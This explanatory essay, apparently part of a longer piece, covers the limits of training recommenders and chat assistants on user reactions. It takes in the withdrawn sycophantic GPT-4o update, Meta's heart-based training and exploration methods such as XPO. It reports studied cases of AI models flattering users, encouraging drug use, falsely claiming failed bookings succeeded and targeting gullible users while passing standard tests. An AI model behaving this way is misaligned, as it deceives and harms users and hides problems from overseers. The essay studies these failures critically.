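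The mathematics can't determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues show that the influence on Bob can seem desirable when the same states and rewards describe a different story. Suppose the new content teaches him a subject he first found tedious and later values. The rewards could be the same, but many people would now trust the later Bob's judgement over the earlier one's.

ParetoUD is meant to avoid choosing between a user's possible sets of preferences. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could come to have. It then excludes any remaining policy if another remaining policy is better under some of those sets and no worse under the rest. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because showing him any conspiracy videos is worse than doing nothing under his original preferences.

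If "doing nothing" means leaving an existing comedy feed as it is, ParetoUD also rules out the introduction to opera, because the user initially rates opera at 0.2 and comedy at 0.5. It permits the repair course if the user, both before and after learning to fix a boiler, would rather have a working one than ten more comedies. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system already has full information about these preferences and how they change. A real feed would have to learn them from users, and it could observe how someone judges opera after ten showings only by showing someone opera ten times.

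## Does the same limit hold for chat assistants trained on user reactions?

A chat assistant's options are all the replies it could write. A language model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens. The propensity of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

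Few of these propensities are exactly zero, so coverage usually holds formally, but this helps very little. If someone asks about an old boiler and the best reply has a one-in-a-trillion probability, the assistant would have to answer that question a trillion times, on average, before a user could react to that reply. Developers also often make the model ignore the least likely tokens at each step, which gives many replies a propensity of exactly zero.

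The exact wording of a reply seldom matters. An assistant can ask for the boiler's model number before giving advice in many different wordings, and the chance that it asks is the sum of their probabilities. The assistant also generalises, so a thumbs-up for that question may make it more likely to ask a similar one about a car. It therefore needs much less exploration than it would with 10^500 unrelated options. But if it almost never asks such questions, its log will contain almost no reactions to them.

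### How reactions enter training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT:

1. Developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on good example replies.
2. The model writes replies to a set of prompts.
3. Several reward signals rate each reply, for example on whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
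4. Training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

Users aren't present in step 3, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their reactions from past ones. It can score millions of replies that no user has seen. Like the prediction for video C, these scores can be wrong if the log contains nothing similar. The reward model also scores only the replies that the assistant writes in step 2.

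Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model, which limits unwanted changes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, write the resulting objective as

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

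$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose one reply has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the starting model writes the rewarded reply once in a million attempts. The best policy writes that reply 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

Those figures assume that the rewards are already known. The model can learn that the rare reply is good only after writing it at least once, which takes about a million attempts on average if the model stays near its starting point. A strong penalty keeps the model there, so the penalty limits both which replies the model tries and how common a good reply can become.

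### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable replies. The company's early assessment was that this change and others, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not measure how much the ratings alone contributed. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too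 much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results from users.

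The A/B test had little chance of revealing the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people use the model. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its replies are good for users. More exploration might only have led the model to flatter users sooner.

### Training an assistant on hearts

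At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues tested user feedback more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), using the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Users give hearts to about one reply in 1,000. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

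The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. This is strong evidence that it can compare versions of the chatbot, but an average is weak evidence of its accuracy on rare kinds of reply.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), but each weighted predicted hearts differently. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests.

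| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent when they calculate significance, though one person may send many. The 9.7% increase is barely significant even on that assumption, so it is much less certain than the 28% increase.

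The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. A question about the model number might be the most useful reply to someone with an old boiler, but it keeps the conversation going and so is less likely to get a heart.

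Training ran for about 10,000 steps in batches of 128, each time picking the best of four candidate replies. If each item in a batch was one prompt, the model wrote about five million candidates. At the baseline rate, roughly 37,000 of them would have contained "bye", which is plenty to learn from. A kind of reply with a one-in-a-billion probability would almost certainly never have appeared, unless training on other replies had made it more likely.

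### How a rare reply can become common

An earlier study with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found that training could greatly change an assistant's behavior. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model whose replies were almost all acceptable apart from some of its advice on risky choices. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received positive or negative ratings, and trained on them.

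Within a few rounds, the assistant had learned to encourage drug use by users who wanted approval for it, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error. The method did not deliberately favour unfamiliar replies, and the researchers were surprised that the assistant found these behaviours by random sampling alone.

One likely explanation is that the model could get there in small steps. Suppose flattery has five levels, and a model at one level writes a reply from the next level up 1% of the time. A model at the lowest level would then have a 0.01⁴ chance, or one in 100 million, of writing a reply from the highest. But if users reward each small increase, training can make the second level normal, and the model will then write replies from the third level 1% of the time. Each step takes about 100 replies on average, so the model can reach the highest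 level after about 400, plus however many the training in between requires.

Training can therefore take an assistant beyond what its starting model would do, provided reactions improve at every step. Reactions to the ten-part boiler course could not improve gradually, because users gained nothing until they finished it. A long conversation to diagnose a fault may be similar if users lose patience with the questions and are grateful only for the solution. Training on reactions may therefore be better at finding flattery than help that takes time to prove useful.

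Williams and colleagues also tested therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to treat those users differently while behaving well with everyone else. It recognised them from background information, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

Mixing in safety data did little to stop this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about its failures but started trying to talk users out of booking.

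These users were language models following the researchers' instructions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. The later cases at OpenAI and Meta show that real reactions can make an assistant more agreeable or effusive. Meta's largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be more vulnerable. However, its results don't establish that the model manipulated anyone.

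Williams and colleagues also point to reports of companies that repeatedly release a chatbot, collect user reactions and retrain it on them. This creates the same feedback loop as in a feed. If one version stops asking about boiler models, later versions have fewer reactions to relearn the habit from.

### Exploring beyond the starting model

When small steps don't lead to a good reply, the system needs another way to find it. Xie and colleagues first prove that a common training method, online Direct Preference Optimization (online DPO), can fail in this case. In each round of online DPO, the current model writes two replies to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

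Their example has only two possible replies, and the starting model almost never writes the better one. If both samples in a round are the same reply, the comparison reveals nothing. The theorem covers any β below about 0.087 and shows that, with some constant probability, every model that online DPO produces falls short of the best possible value by at least 1/8 for the first

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

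rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01, and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

Weakening the penalty makes the problem worse. A weaker penalty lets the ideal policy rely on replies that the starting model hardly ever writes, which puts that policy further from where training begins. But online DPO still samples from its current model, and nothing moves that model towards replies it hasn't tried.

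Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds such a push. It takes one reply from the current model and one, $\tilde y_i$, from the starting model. After each round it chooses the model that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)-\sum_i\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{+})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{-})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-})}\right),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the preferred reply in round $i$, $y_i^{-}$ is the other one, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The second sum is the DPO objective, which fits the comparisons. The first is the exploration bonus, and α sets its size.

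Suppose the two possible replies are A and B, and every sample so far has been A. Comparing A with itself contributes the same amount to the second sum whatever the model does, so ordinary DPO leaves the model unchanged. The first sum gets smaller as A becomes less likely, so XPO shifts probability to B and soon samples it, which is the same kind of optimism as in UCB. If B turns out to be worse, the comparisons between A and B shift probability back to A.

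The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on *coverability*, which is the largest number of times more likely any permitted model could make any reply than the best single way of sampling replies would. With two replies, coverability is at most 2, because no model can make either reply more than twice as likely as sampling each half the time. Methods that rely on the starting model depend on the same ratio measured against that model, which could be a million if it writes the better reply once in a million attempts.

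XPO's guarantee is weaker for chat assistants than it sounds. If each possible 100-token reply had a permitted model that produced it with certainty, coverability would be 10^500, so the guarantee is useful only when the permitted models are far more restricted or alike. It also assumes that people judge replies by a fixed reward function and that the computer can minimize a difficult objective after every round. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites work by Foster and others (2025) showing that reinforcement learning in many cases needs good coverage by the starting model to succeed. This may be compatible with XPO's theorem, which concerns the number of comparisons and not the computing needed to use them.

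Xie and colleagues used XPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds, with another model comparing replies. The trained model scored 29.4 and 27.2 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. The researchers warn that repeating a training run can change these scores by three or four points. Because both gains are smaller than that and no users took part, the experiment is weak evidence that the bonus finds replies people would prefer.

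### Can training produce abilities the starting model lacked?

Researchers have studied this question mostly with mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

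| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average success rate in a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but its average chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 50%.

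Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming problems and in problems that include images. In a competition with 30 mathematics problems, a trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its starting model had solved. They also read some of the successful solutions to the hardest problems and found that most were not lucky guesses.

The training method helps explain this. It compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts, typically eight. If all eight fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight.

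A small penalty for departing from the starting model left the success rate with one attempt about the same but greatly reduced the rate with 128 attempts. Taking 32 attempts per problem instead of eight helped slightly. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve, which makes sense because those included solutions the weaker model would not have produced.

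Later work disputes the conclusion that training adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model also stopped solving some problems it could solve before, so the total number of solvable problems could fall. When the researchers kept only the updates from problems with no successes in eight attempts, that total rose above the starting model's on difficult tests.

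This shows that a falling total doesn't rule out new abilities, but 256 failures don't prove that the starting model could never have succeeded. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can produce new solutions by making the model better at the individual steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, perhaps through practice on easier problems, the model completes all ten about 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on definition.

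*What Broke & Why* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues after a small test on a 14-billion-parameter model. Success in one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls the answer decisive, but that fall would be only one problem on a test of 30. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, considers the dispute unresolved and suggests that training may produce new behaviour mainly on tasks at the edge of what the starting model can do. Yue and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

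All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, not from engagement. A program can grade 256 attempts at a mathematics problem and find the correct one without involving a user. An assistant answering a question about a boiler normally shows one reply, and only a reward model can pick out the best of 256 candidates before the user sees it. A reward model trained on heart reactions may score a cheerful goodbye above that reply.
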